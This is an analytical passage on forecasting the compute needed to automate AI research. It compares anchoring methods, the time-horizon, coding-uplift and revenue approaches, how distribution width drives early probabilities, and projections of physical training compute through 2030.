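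A 2025 update of Davidson's model reverses the calculation by starting from existing systems. It assumes that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate 2.5% of AI R&D, and puts them at about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. It then adds the compute needed to go from 2.5% to 100%, which gives a requirement of about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly 4 orders of magnitude below Davidson's figure. In the model, this change alone moves full automation from 2040 to 2032.

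Suppose that between 1% and 20%, each doubling of the share of tasks takes the same number of OOMs. Going from 1% to 20% takes 2 OOMs, so going from 1% to 2.5% takes 2 × log 2.5 / log 20, or 0.6. That leaves 5.4 of the original 6 OOMs, and 10^27 × 10^5.4 is about 2 × 10^32. The table repeats this calculation for other shares and for the total distances of 4.5 and 8 OOMs in the update's aggressive and conservative scenarios, scaling the whole curve in proportion.

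| Share of AI R&D automated in late 2024 | 4.5 OOMs from 1% to 100% | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 × 10^31 | 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 2.5% | 10^31 | 2 × 10^32 | 1.5 × 10^34 |
| 10% | 2 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 | 9 × 10^32 |

The compute requirement depends more on the distance than on what AI can do today. Raising the distance from 4.5 to 8 OOMs adds about 3 OOMs to the requirement, while raising the estimate of what AI can do today from 1% to 10% lowers it by only 1.5 OOMs at the central distance of 6 OOMs. Any error in the starting point of 10^27 shifts the requirement by the same number of OOMs, and the update's sizes for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are guesses based on the prices their developers charge.

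The update also applies a share of AI R&D to a curve that Davidson drew for the whole economy. In the model's settings, AI can do 20% of AI R&D tasks by the time it can do 6% of all economic tasks. If the same ratio held at lower levels of automation, 2.5% of AI R&D would correspond to about 0.8% of the economy. Automating every cognitive task would then take slightly over 10^33 FLOP, and 2 × 10^32 FLOP would be closer to the requirement for automating AI research.

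### The shape of the automation curve

The table depends on how the compute requirement rises between automating a small share of tasks and automating all of them, and a published critique of Davidson's model found a strange assumption about that curve. His code divides the gap into seven equal steps. It places 50% automation four steps below full automation, 20% seven steps below, 10% eight and a half, and 5% nine and a half. With a gap of 4 OOMs, each step is 0.57 OOMs, and AI can do 5% of tasks at 10^30.6 FLOP.

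Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than she thought, perhaps because they require enormous amounts of reinforcement learning. She raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 and leaves 20% automation at 10^32. The gap between them grows to 7 OOMs and each step to 1 OOM, so the requirement for 5% automation falls to 10^29.5, about a twelfth of its previous value. In the full model, the surge of investment that begins when AI can automate 6% of tasks then starts about two and a half years earlier.

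Nothing about the world justifies this connection. The critic suggests a curve that instead sets the requirements below 20% at fixed fractions of the requirement for 20%. That fixes the problem, but the new curve is no better supported by data than the old one. The critic also objects that the model varies its inputs independently, even though the obstacles that widen the gap might also make it harder for AI to substitute for human researchers.

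Re-anchoring the model changes how the gap affects its forecasts. Davidson holds full automation fixed, so a wider gap means that AI starts automating tasks with less compute, whereas the 2025 update holds the present system fixed, so a wider gap pushes full automation further away. The same change to the gap therefore moves their forecasts in opposite directions, and comparing them requires knowing which end of the curve is fixed.

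Progress may also be uneven. If one missing ability, such as learning on the job, prevents AI from doing half of all tasks, the share it can do will rise slowly until developers solve that problem, and then jump. Davidson replies that sceptics can treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale from today's AI to AI that can do everything. This makes the model usable, but then the fact that AI does 2.5% of tasks is little evidence of how far away 100% is.

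### The time horizon of an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) estimates the compute requirement from benchmark trends rather than starting with a share of tasks. It argues that these trends are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain. It uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The forecasters choose the horizon an Automated Coder would need, estimate how fast horizons have grown with effective compute, and extend that relationship to find the effective compute at which models would reach the chosen horizon.

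Two judgements control the result. The first is the time horizon an AI must reach to count as an Automated Coder. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, has used about 130 years. Hardly any programming task takes one person that long, but benchmarks are imperfect proxies for real work, and an Automated Coder has to replace a company's entire coding staff, which are reasons to set the requirement higher. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, is unsure whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would take 100 years, a difference of about ten doublings. METR's longest tasks take people around 16 hours, so 130 years is 14 doublings beyond them.

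The second judgement is whether successive doublings get easier. If horizons double every 5.5 months while effective compute grows 13-fold a year, each doubling takes about 0.5 OOMs of effective compute. The table starts from a hypothetical system with a one-hour horizon and counts a year as 2,000 working hours. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% fewer OOMs than the one before.

| Horizon required | Doublings | OOMs if every doubling costs the same | OOMs if each costs 10% less |
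|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 130 years | 18 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | Infinite | Never reached | 5.0 |

If each doubling of the time horizon takes the same increase in compute, requiring a horizon of 130 years rather than one month raises the estimate by more than 5 orders of magnitude. If each doubling takes 10% less than the last, the difference is 1.5 orders of magnitude, and even an unlimited horizon is within reach. Assuming that doublings get easier therefore lowers the requirement and makes the choice of horizon matter less. Thomas Kwa points out in a METR note that changing this parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Project's model. With Kokotajlo's other settings, removing the assumption delays the Automated Coder by five years.

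The forecasters argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so its horizon must go to infinity at some finite level of compute. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that even a superintelligent system is finite, so it would always have some horizon, even if that horizon grew from 100 years to 10,000 and people could no longer measure it. The reply concedes that ordinary exponential growth is generally more common but maintains that METR's trend is an exception.

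An Automated Coder needs a long horizon, not an infinite one, so this argument about infinity leaves open how hard the next 10 or 20 doublings will be. Doublings could get easier even if the horizon always stays finite, for example because planning a two-year project takes few skills that a one-year project doesn't. They could also stay equally hard until the horizon is well past 130 years and only then get easier.

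Recent data don't settle the question either. METR's trend has been steeper since 2024, as the theory would predict. Kokotajlo is inclined to doubt that the theory explains this, because progress also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially. He thinks the more likely cause is that companies greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same pace once it makes up most of their training compute. He also worries about the measurements, because the people who set the human times for the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who set them for the shorter ones, and METR's curve-fitting sometimes lowers a model's horizon when the model gets better at some tasks.

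### Coding speed and revenue as anchors

By August 2026 the forecasters had largely accepted these criticisms. The AI Futures Project's update says the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder or whether any finite horizon does. It adds two other ways of setting the requirement and combines all three, giving the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

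In the simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, an Automated Coder requires only about 2 OOMs more effective compute than was available in mid-2026.

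The end point is much less uncertain for uplift than for time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 20 to the full model's 32 adds only 0.7 doublings, whereas raising the required horizon from one month to 100 years adds ten. But the starting point is more uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound on today's uplift, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Reaching 20 takes 8.9 doublings from 1.04 and 2.7 from 4. At 5 months per doubling, the requirement would be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.1 OOMs away. The doubling time is also disputed, and Anthropic's surveys imply one closer to 2 months before any correction.

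The full model converts uplift into a curve showing the share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. Today's uplift sets one point on the curve, and the growth rate of uplift sets its slope. The forecasters then use the curve to estimate the compute at which a company would rather lose its human coders than its AI. This method is close to Davidson's, but it covers a narrower set of tasks and uses a speed-up instead of an economic share.

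The revenue method extrapolates the leading AI company's annualised revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters guess a company's annualised revenue when it first has an Automated Coder, then use the trend to find the corresponding capability level. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and the share of compute a company uses to serve customers, which have little to do with the training requirement.

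All three methods give similar dates, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weak evidence that the dates are right, because the same people chose the inputs for every method and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland saw the results of the simplified uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters. The methods also share a projection of effective compute growth, so an error in it would shift all three dates together.

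### From brain estimates to judgements about tasks

A forecaster who anchors in present AI systems doesn't have to give weight to the compute of all evolution or decide how many FLOP match a synapse. Barnett's standard deviation of 3 OOMs is smaller than the roughly 4 for Cotra's anchors. But his central value depends on how much too high he thinks the imitation bound is, and the underlying formula gives a wider spread than Cotra's anchors do. Barnett takes one FLOP with 2023 algorithms to be worth about two with 2022 algorithms, which makes his 10^32 equal to the 2025 update's 2 × 10^32. This match is only weak support for either estimate, because neither follows from measurements.

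The share of tasks that AI has automated is particularly hard to compare across forecasts because forecasters define it differently. Davidson defines it as a share of economic value. Kwa's model for METR ties it to the speed-up that AI provides, so if AI doubles the output of research labour, it has automated half the tasks. Kwa puts the share in January 2026 at 25% to 50%, at least ten times the 2025 update's figure for late 2024. AI improved a great deal in between, but part of the increase may come from the change of definition.

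Forecasters who agree on what share of tasks AI can do may still differ on how much more effective compute full automation needs. On Davidson's coded curve with a gap of 4 OOMs, a system that can do 25% to 50% of tasks is 2.3 to 3.6 OOMs from full automation. On Kwa's curve, the same system is 3 to 10.4 OOMs from 99% automation. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses and says David Rein would keep the slowest-case slope but lower the fastest-case one, which raises the minimum distance to 4.2 OOMs. Kwa considers the relationship between effective compute and the automation of real tasks one of the two main uncertainties in such forecasts.

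Most of the uncertainty now comes from judgements about tasks, and the remaining range still spans several orders of magnitude. The August 2026 update calls the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". If that is right, the compute requirement is partly a convention, and two systems with the same effective compute could differ in how much research they can automate.

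One advantage of the new judgements over the old ones is that experiments can improve them. No one can observe whether evolution's computation is the right comparison, but researchers can measure how much the automated share rises with each order of magnitude of effective compute. Kwa suggests repeating uplift studies over time and giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones. Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate from good coding-uplift studies run every six months, but no such series existed when he wrote that in December 2025.

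## What the width of a distribution does to early probability

Two forecasters can agree on the median compute requirement and still disagree by a factor of thousands about the chance of meeting the requirement soon. Early success usually depends on the lower tail of the distribution, and the probability in that tail depends on the distribution's width. The standard deviation ranges from about 3 OOMs for Barnett's estimate to about 7 for the uncorrected Direct Approach.

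### The calculation

Suppose R, the base-10 logarithm of the requirement, follows a normal curve with median m and standard deviation σ. If effective compute reaches E, the reachable mass is

P(R ≤ E) = Φ((E − m) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Only the ratio matters, so doubling the distance to the median and doubling the width leaves the probability unchanged. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that developers can reach 10^32 FLOP of effective compute.

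| Standard deviation (OOMs) | Median 10^36 | Median 10^34 | Median 10^32 | Median 10^31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 2% | 50% | 84% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 50% | 69% |
| 3 | 9% | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| 5 | 21% | 34% | 50% | 58% |
| 10 | 34% | 42% | 50% | 54% |

Widening a distribution moves probability from the centre to both tails. This raises the chance of early success if the median is above 10^32, and so out of reach, and lowers it if the median is within reach. Widening alone never moves that chance across 50%. Someone who thinks the requirement is probably within reach should therefore become less confident of early automation on learning that the estimate is very uncertain.

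An error in the median also changes the reachable mass by a smaller factor when the distribution is wide. Moving the median from 10^36 to 10^35 raises the reachable mass about 43-fold, from 0.003% to 0.13%, when the standard deviation is 1 OOM, but only from 21% to 27% when it is 5 OOMs.

The shape of the tail matters most for narrow curves. A logistic curve is similar to a normal one but has heavier tails. With a median of 10^36 and a standard deviation of 1 OOM, it puts 0.07% below 10^32, about 22 times as much as the normal curve. With a standard deviation of 5 OOMs, the logistic curve puts 19% below 10^32 and the normal curve 21%. The table's 0.003% is therefore much less reliable than its 21%, because nobody knows the shape of a distribution four standard deviations from its centre.

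Very wide curves have a different problem in that they put probability on amounts of compute that developers may already have used without automating AI research. With a median of 10^31 and a standard deviation of 5 OOMs, nearly half of the 58% lies below 10^28. A forecaster would have to remove any of that probability that experience has ruled out.

### Flat curves and peaked ones

A log-uniform distribution gives every order of magnitude (OOM) between two endpoints the same probability. If a forecaster spreads 90% of the probability this way from 10^26 to 10^44 FLOP and keeps 10% for the possibility that no amount would be enough, each OOM carries 5 percentage points. The probability gained in a year then depends only on how many of those OOMs effective compute crosses that year.

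Leopold Aschenbrenner makes roughly this argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He used to think it unreasonable to put so much probability on this decade, but changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty should be over OOMs of effective compute, not over years. He estimates that effective compute will grow by more than 10 OOMs this decade, whereas Moore's law at its best gave 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade. On the flat curve above, 10 OOMs add 50 percentage points of probability, and a decade of Moore's law adds 5 to 7.5. The most probable single year is then one in which compute is growing fastest, even if the median year is much later.

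With a mixture of anchors, each OOM adds a different amount of probability. The next table compares the flat curve with a six-peak mixture and a single bell curve, both of which also reserve 10%. The six peaks use Cotra's medians and weights, with a standard deviation of 1 OOM around each anchor. The bell curve has the same centre and standard deviation as the whole mixture.

| Effective compute rises from | Log-uniform | Single bell curve | Six peaks |
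|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 to 10^29 | 5 points | 2.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 10^30 to 10^31 | 5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| 10^32 to 10^33 | 5 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 10^34 to 10^35 | 5 | 10.0 | 13.9 |
| 10^36 to 10^37 | 5 | 8.6 | 3.8 |

With six peaks, the step from 10^34 to 10^35 adds more than three times as much probability as the step from 10^36 to 10^37, because it passes the medium-horizon anchor. For a forecaster who accepts the peaks, an error of 1 OOM in projected effective compute matters a good deal near one of them. If the anchors are uncertain enough for their peaks to merge, the single bell curve is adequate.

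### Reserving probability for "no amount is enough"

If we assign probability q to the case where no amount of compute is enough, the reachable probability becomes (1 − q) × Φ((E − m) / σ). Setting q to 10% lowers every estimate by a tenth, so higher estimates lose more percentage points. An estimate of 21% falls to 19%, and one of 84% falls to 76%.

Karnofsky gives two reasons on Cold Takes why transformative AI could take far longer than the anchors imply. Training data and environments for some crucial tasks may be extremely hard to get, and some tasks may not be learnable even with large amounts of trial and error. Only the second reason clearly justifies the reserve, since better data might still arrive and make the requirement finite again. He also thinks a breakthrough in algorithm design, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could make the massive trial and error unnecessary. A forecaster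 who adds a reserve for unexpected obstacles but nothing for such a breakthrough shifts the distribution upward, and should have a reason for it.

Whether a forecaster puts 10% on "never" or on 10^60 FLOP makes no practical difference by 2030. It might matter later, because better algorithms can lower a finite requirement.

The calculation above treats 10^36 as the median of the finite part of the curve. If a forecaster instead means that 10^36 is the median of the whole distribution, including the reserve, then the finite part has to reach 56% at that point. With a standard deviation of 5 OOMs, the finite part's median is then 10^35.3, and the reachable mass is 23% instead of 19%.

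### The argument from ignorance

People who find early automation plausible often appeal to how little anyone knows about the requirement. Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. Nobody can state the requirement to within a few orders of magnitude.
2. Someone this ignorant of a quantity's scale should spread their belief over its orders of magnitude.
3. Nothing known makes the orders of magnitude just above today's training runs especially unlikely.
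4. Effective compute will cross several of them within a few years.

A non-negligible share of the probability therefore falls within those few years. Suppose the plausible range is 16 OOMs wide, the reserve is 10%, and developers cross the bottom 4 OOMs of the range. The chance of crossing the threshold is then 0.9 × 4/16, or about 23%. To lower it to 5%, a sceptic would have to either widen the range to 72 OOMs or raise the reserve to 80%. Both are strong claims, so the sceptic does better to dispute a premise.

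The spread of published estimates supports the first premise well. Toby Ord gives a further reason to accept something like it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He argues that well-informed people still disagree about when AI will transform the world, and that anyone giving a narrow forecast must be nearly certain the others are wrong. His own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He also points out that individual forecasts are already broad. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

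Ord's argument is about years, though, and a wide spread over years doesn't require an equally wide spread over compute. Suppose effective compute is now 10^28 and grows by 1 OOM a year for five years, then by a quarter of an OOM a year. If the compute requirement follows a bell curve centred on 10^33 with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs, the median is 5 years away and the 80% interval runs from about 1 year to 20. The curve is symmetric in OOMs, so the long tail of late years comes from the slowdown. People who disagree about dates may agree on the compute requirement but disagree about growth rates or about what counts as transformative.

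The second premise depends on a choice of scale that ignorance alone can't justify. If belief were spread evenly over FLOP instead of over powers of ten, a range from 10^28 to 10^40 would have only about one hundred-millionth of its probability below 10^32. The logarithmic scale is still sensible here, because budgets and algorithmic gains grow by multiplication and model performance has tended to improve by similar amounts each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. The argument therefore relies on these facts about AI as well as on ignorance.

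Yudkowsky disputes the third premise in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with past forecasters. One character argues that anyone unsure when AI will arrive should hold a broad distribution centred on Moravec's estimate, for lack of a better one. Yudkowsky replies that a number can be too irrelevant to serve as a centre. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will be able to draw 20 watts, because machines use energy so differently from brains. He thinks they use computation just as differently. He argues that the compute required depends on how much people know about building AI, which we can't learn from biology, and that widening the distribution around a bad median only makes the forecast harder to prove wrong.

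Yudkowsky is right that widening a distribution doesn't correct a wrong median. In the first table, with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs, the reachable mass runs from 9% to 63% depending on the median. But his objection doesn't support a low early probability. Someone who rejects the biological median without replacing it has no grounds for saying that the next few OOMs won't be enough, and Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

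### Does the answer just reflect the chosen width?

The width of the distribution largely determines the early probability. With the median fixed at 10^36, the probability that 10^32 is enough can be almost anything from zero to a third, and no experiment has measured the width. A forecaster who widens the distribution from 3 orders of magnitude to 5 because 3 felt overconfident more than doubles the early probability without any new evidence about AI.

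The same criticism applies more strongly to a narrow curve. If the median is 4 OOMs out of reach, a probability below 1% requires a standard deviation under 1.7 OOMs, which means being two-thirds sure that the median is right to within a factor of about 50. A probability below 5% requires a standard deviation under 2.4 OOMs. Published medians are so far apart that hardly anyone can claim such precision. Standard deviations of 3, 4 and 7 OOMs give probabilities of 9%, 16% and 28%.

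So when the median is about 4 orders of magnitude away, the argument from ignorance can justify calling the early probability "not negligible", but not choosing 20% over 10%. A forecaster who reports such a figure ought to report the distribution's width with it. If the median is 10 orders of magnitude away, less than 1% of the distribution is within reach, even with a standard deviation of 4 orders of magnitude.

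### Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude

In 2021 Kokotajlo argued that the upper half of Cotra's distribution was far too heavy. He imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that by 2020 developers could use 10^35 FLOP instead of the roughly 10^23 they actually used. Researchers would have the ideas of 2020 and five years to use the new machines. He then asked how likely it was that one of their projects would produce transformative AI. That probability is the share of the requirement distribution, with 2020 algorithms, that lies below 10^35 FLOP.

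He described five projects that such a budget would allow:

- A game-playing network like AlphaStar but the size of a human brain, trained on some 30,000 games and then on text, images and video.
- A language model with 10^17 parameters, whose copies call one another to break down large tasks, with repeated selection of the best-performing arrangements.
- An evolutionary search in a simulated world, which would have to succeed with a millionth of the compute in Cotra's evolution anchor.
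- Engineering software that runs very detailed simulations and tests thousands of variations on each design.
- A simulated brain, filled in at random where scans lack detail. A simulated year would cost about 10^25 FLOP, which leaves room for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Kokotajlo thought all five would probably work. He gave a 90% chance that at least one would produce transformative AI, and said he would have given 99% if he had ignored other people's disagreement. Cotra's median is close to 10^35, so her corresponding probability is about 50%. Kokotajlo estimated that raising it to 80% would make her median date roughly ten years earlier.

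The early probability depends on how a forecaster spreads the probability added below 10^35. If a bell curve has a median of 10^36 and a standard deviation of 5 OOMs, scaling it so that 90% lies below 10^35, without changing its shape there, raises the share below 10^32 from 21% to 45%. But one critic pointed out that Kokotajlo designed his examples around a budget of 10^35, so they give no reason to think much smaller budgets would be enough. A forecaster persuaded by the examples alone might hold a narrow curve centred on 10^33.7 with a standard deviation of 1 OOM, which also puts 90% below 10^35 but only 4% below 10^32. Kokotajlo answered that someone who rules out the high requirements should redistribute that probability over all the remaining ones. This is right for a forecaster whose distribution was already wide, but it adds little at the low end if they started with almost no probability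 there.

His 90% is open to question too. A reviewer objected that a figure like 100 million model calls sounds enormous but has no known connection to any capability. Another critic calculated that a similar search over simulated nematodes, which have 302 neurons, would cost about $3, but he knew of nobody who had produced a working worm that way. Kokotajlo suspected that worms are harder to simulate per neuron than people, but said he hadn't read enough of the research to be sure.

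The number of projects also adds less than it appears to, because most of the five rely on large-scale trial and error to find abilities that nobody knows how to design. If some crucial ability can't be found that way, most of them fail together. Five projects that each had a 50% chance and failed independently would produce at least one success 97% of the time, but shared causes of failure make that probability lower. The argument is still a good reason to doubt a distribution that puts half its mass above 10^35, but it is a much weaker guide to how much of the mass lies within a few orders of magnitude of existing systems.

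### Uncertainty about growth

All the calculations so far treat E as known. The compute requirement is fixed, so uncertainty about it is the same whichever year is being forecast. But uncertainty about growth increases with the length of the forecast, because a small error in the yearly rate becomes a large error in effective compute after a decade. Growth is also easier to learn about, since researchers can estimate it every year but can only confirm a requirement by meeting it.

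Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for leaving out this second kind of uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress, rather than distributions that change over time. His own adaptation moved the median date from about 2052 to 2036, mainly through faster algorithmic progress and a lower estimate of the computation the model would need. It still used single values for the growth rates, so he widened his personal forecast by hand to compensate.

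If the two uncertainties are independent, their variances add. Write σ_R for the standard deviation of the requirement, σ_E for that of effective compute on the chosen date, and Ē for its central value. Then

P(R ≤ E) = Φ((Ē − m) / √(σ_R² + σ_E²))

Suppose the growth rate is uncertain by 0.25 OOMs a year and whatever rate turns out to be true persists. After ten years σ_E is 2.5 OOMs. (If each year's growth varied independently instead, the errors would partly cancel and σ_E would be only 0.8.) With Ē at 32, the results are:

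| σ_R (OOMs) | Median 10^36, growth known | Median 10^36, growth uncertain | Median 10^31, growth known | Median 10^31, growth uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 7% | 84% | 64% |
| 3 | 9% | 15% | 63% | 60% |
| 5 | 21% | 24% | 58% | 57% |

Hobbhahn's criticism matters much more for a narrow requirement distribution than for a wide one. At a width of 4 OOMs, close to that of the simplified anchors, adding the growth uncertainty raises the early probability from 16% to 20%. Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that using distributions might have exposed the importance of these inputs and left more room for very early AI. That probably would have helped, but the larger error was in the central growth rate. By the figures he reports, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while the model assumed 3.6-fold. Over ten years, that difference shifts Ē by 4.7 OOMs, which would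 raise the early probability from 16% to 57%.

For a date four years away, the same uncertainty about growth gives a σ_E of 1 OOM. If the median requirement is 10^36 and σ_R is 3 OOMs, including this σ_E raises the probability that the requirement is reachable from 9% to 10%. The width of a forecast for 2030 therefore comes mostly from uncertainty about the requirement.

These probabilities also assume that requirements and growth are independent. If the problems that make research hard to automate also slow algorithmic progress, high requirements will tend to come with low growth, which makes the gap between them more uncertain. In the ten-year example with a σ_R of 3 OOMs, a correlation of −0.5 raises the probability from 15% to 20%. If a high requirement leaves more room for improving algorithms, the correlation is positive, and at +0.5 the probability falls to 8%.

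## How much physical training compute could exist by 2030

If recent growth continues, the largest training run at the start of 2030 will use about 10^29 FLOP, a hundred times as much as the largest published estimate for a 2026 model. Slower or faster growth could lower or raise that figure by about half an order of magnitude. These figures measure physical compute, C(t) in the formula.

### One run or a whole company

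The requirement distributions refer to a single training run, so C(t) is the compute of the largest run, not a developer's total compute for the year. Developers also use their chips to run experiments, generate training data, train models they never release, and serve users.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025 (90% interval about 1.25 to 2.2 million), 17 times as many as two years earlier. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. If the chips average 30% of that, the fleet performs about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. In 2025 roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training, and the rest to serving users.

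A final training run uses only a small part of the research half. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

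Using OpenAI's yearly total in the formula instead of a training run of 10^27 FLOP would overstate C(t) by 1.2 OOMs. The total still matters, because experiments produce better algorithms and an automated researcher needs chips to run on. A developer can also change the share of its compute that goes to one training run. All of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if the connections between them had been fast enough.

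### The largest run so far

Epoch AI lists xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives a figure nearly twice as high, almost 10^27 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and about 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, takes the same Astra figure from The New York Times. These are outside estimates, since the large developers don't publish the details of their training.

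The hardware provides a rough check on the figure of "almost 10^27" FLOP. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for training. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says, without attribution, that the run lasted 90 to 120 days. Each GPU of this generation peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit format, and Denain and Wu assume that pretraining on an older chip achieves 15% to 35% of the peak. Multiplying these numbers gives 3 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts "almost 10^27" at the top of the range. It is a reasonable starting point, but it could be half an OOM too high.

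Other developers may have done larger training runs without disclosing them. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates are adequate for a list of large models, but using them to study how capability depends on compute would be circular.

Astra used less training compute than the trend predicts. Growth of 4 to 5x per year from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 2.5 to 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The training compute of OpenAI's flagship models grew about 3x per year from GPT-4 to Astra. Neither comparison is strong evidence of a slowdown, because each uses only two data points and the Astra figure is uncertain, but they are a reason to take growth of 3x per year seriously.

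### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's training compute hasn't grown with every release. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes to better post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. Most earlier language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods in 2024 allowed a model to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining by adding post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million and still spend $2 million on post-training.

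OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much new training data when OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release something. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the smaller run didn't mean that the company had run out of chips or given up on scale.

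The forecast counts this saving as algorithmic progress, in G(t), although it temporarily lowered the physical compute used to train the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times as much training compute as GPT-4, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. A trend fitted to the best models would therefore have greatly underestimated the compute available for a single run.

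The saving was also hard to repeat. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would then require a larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 probably did. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. In 90 days, 100,000 of Astra's faster chips could exceed even the high end of that range.

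### From dollars to FLOP

The compute of a run is the product of four quantities:

C = D × p × u × T

D is the cost of the computing cluster, p the peak FLOP per second that a dollar buys, u the fraction of that peak the chips achieve, and T the length of the run in seconds. The cluster costs far more than a single run because its owner can use it for years. Infobae estimates that Astra's run cost $500 million to $1 billion at rental prices, while buying and housing the same number of chips would cost around $12 billion at the price below.

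According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. That gives a p of about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Four more years at that rate would raise p to about 5.7 × 10^10.

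For D, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) offers three scenarios for the largest cluster of 2030. The median is $200 billion, which continues the growth in investment of about 3 times a year. The conservative figure is $30 billion, if disappointing progress stops the growth, and the aggressive one is $1 trillion, if investors expect widespread automation soon. With a 100-day run at 30% of peak, the median scenario gives

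2 × 10^11 × 5.7 × 10^10 × 0.3 × 8.6 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

This is about half an OOM below the 10^29 from extrapolating the trend, but p may be too low. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports a newer Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Training in a lower-precision number format could also make the chips about 1.5 times as fast, based on the peak speeds Denain and Wu use. The last column of the table includes both adjustments.

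| Largest cluster in 2030 | Chips improve 30% a year | Chips improve 49% a year, faster format |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 4 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| $200 billion | 3 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^28 |
| $1 trillion | 1.5 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^29 |

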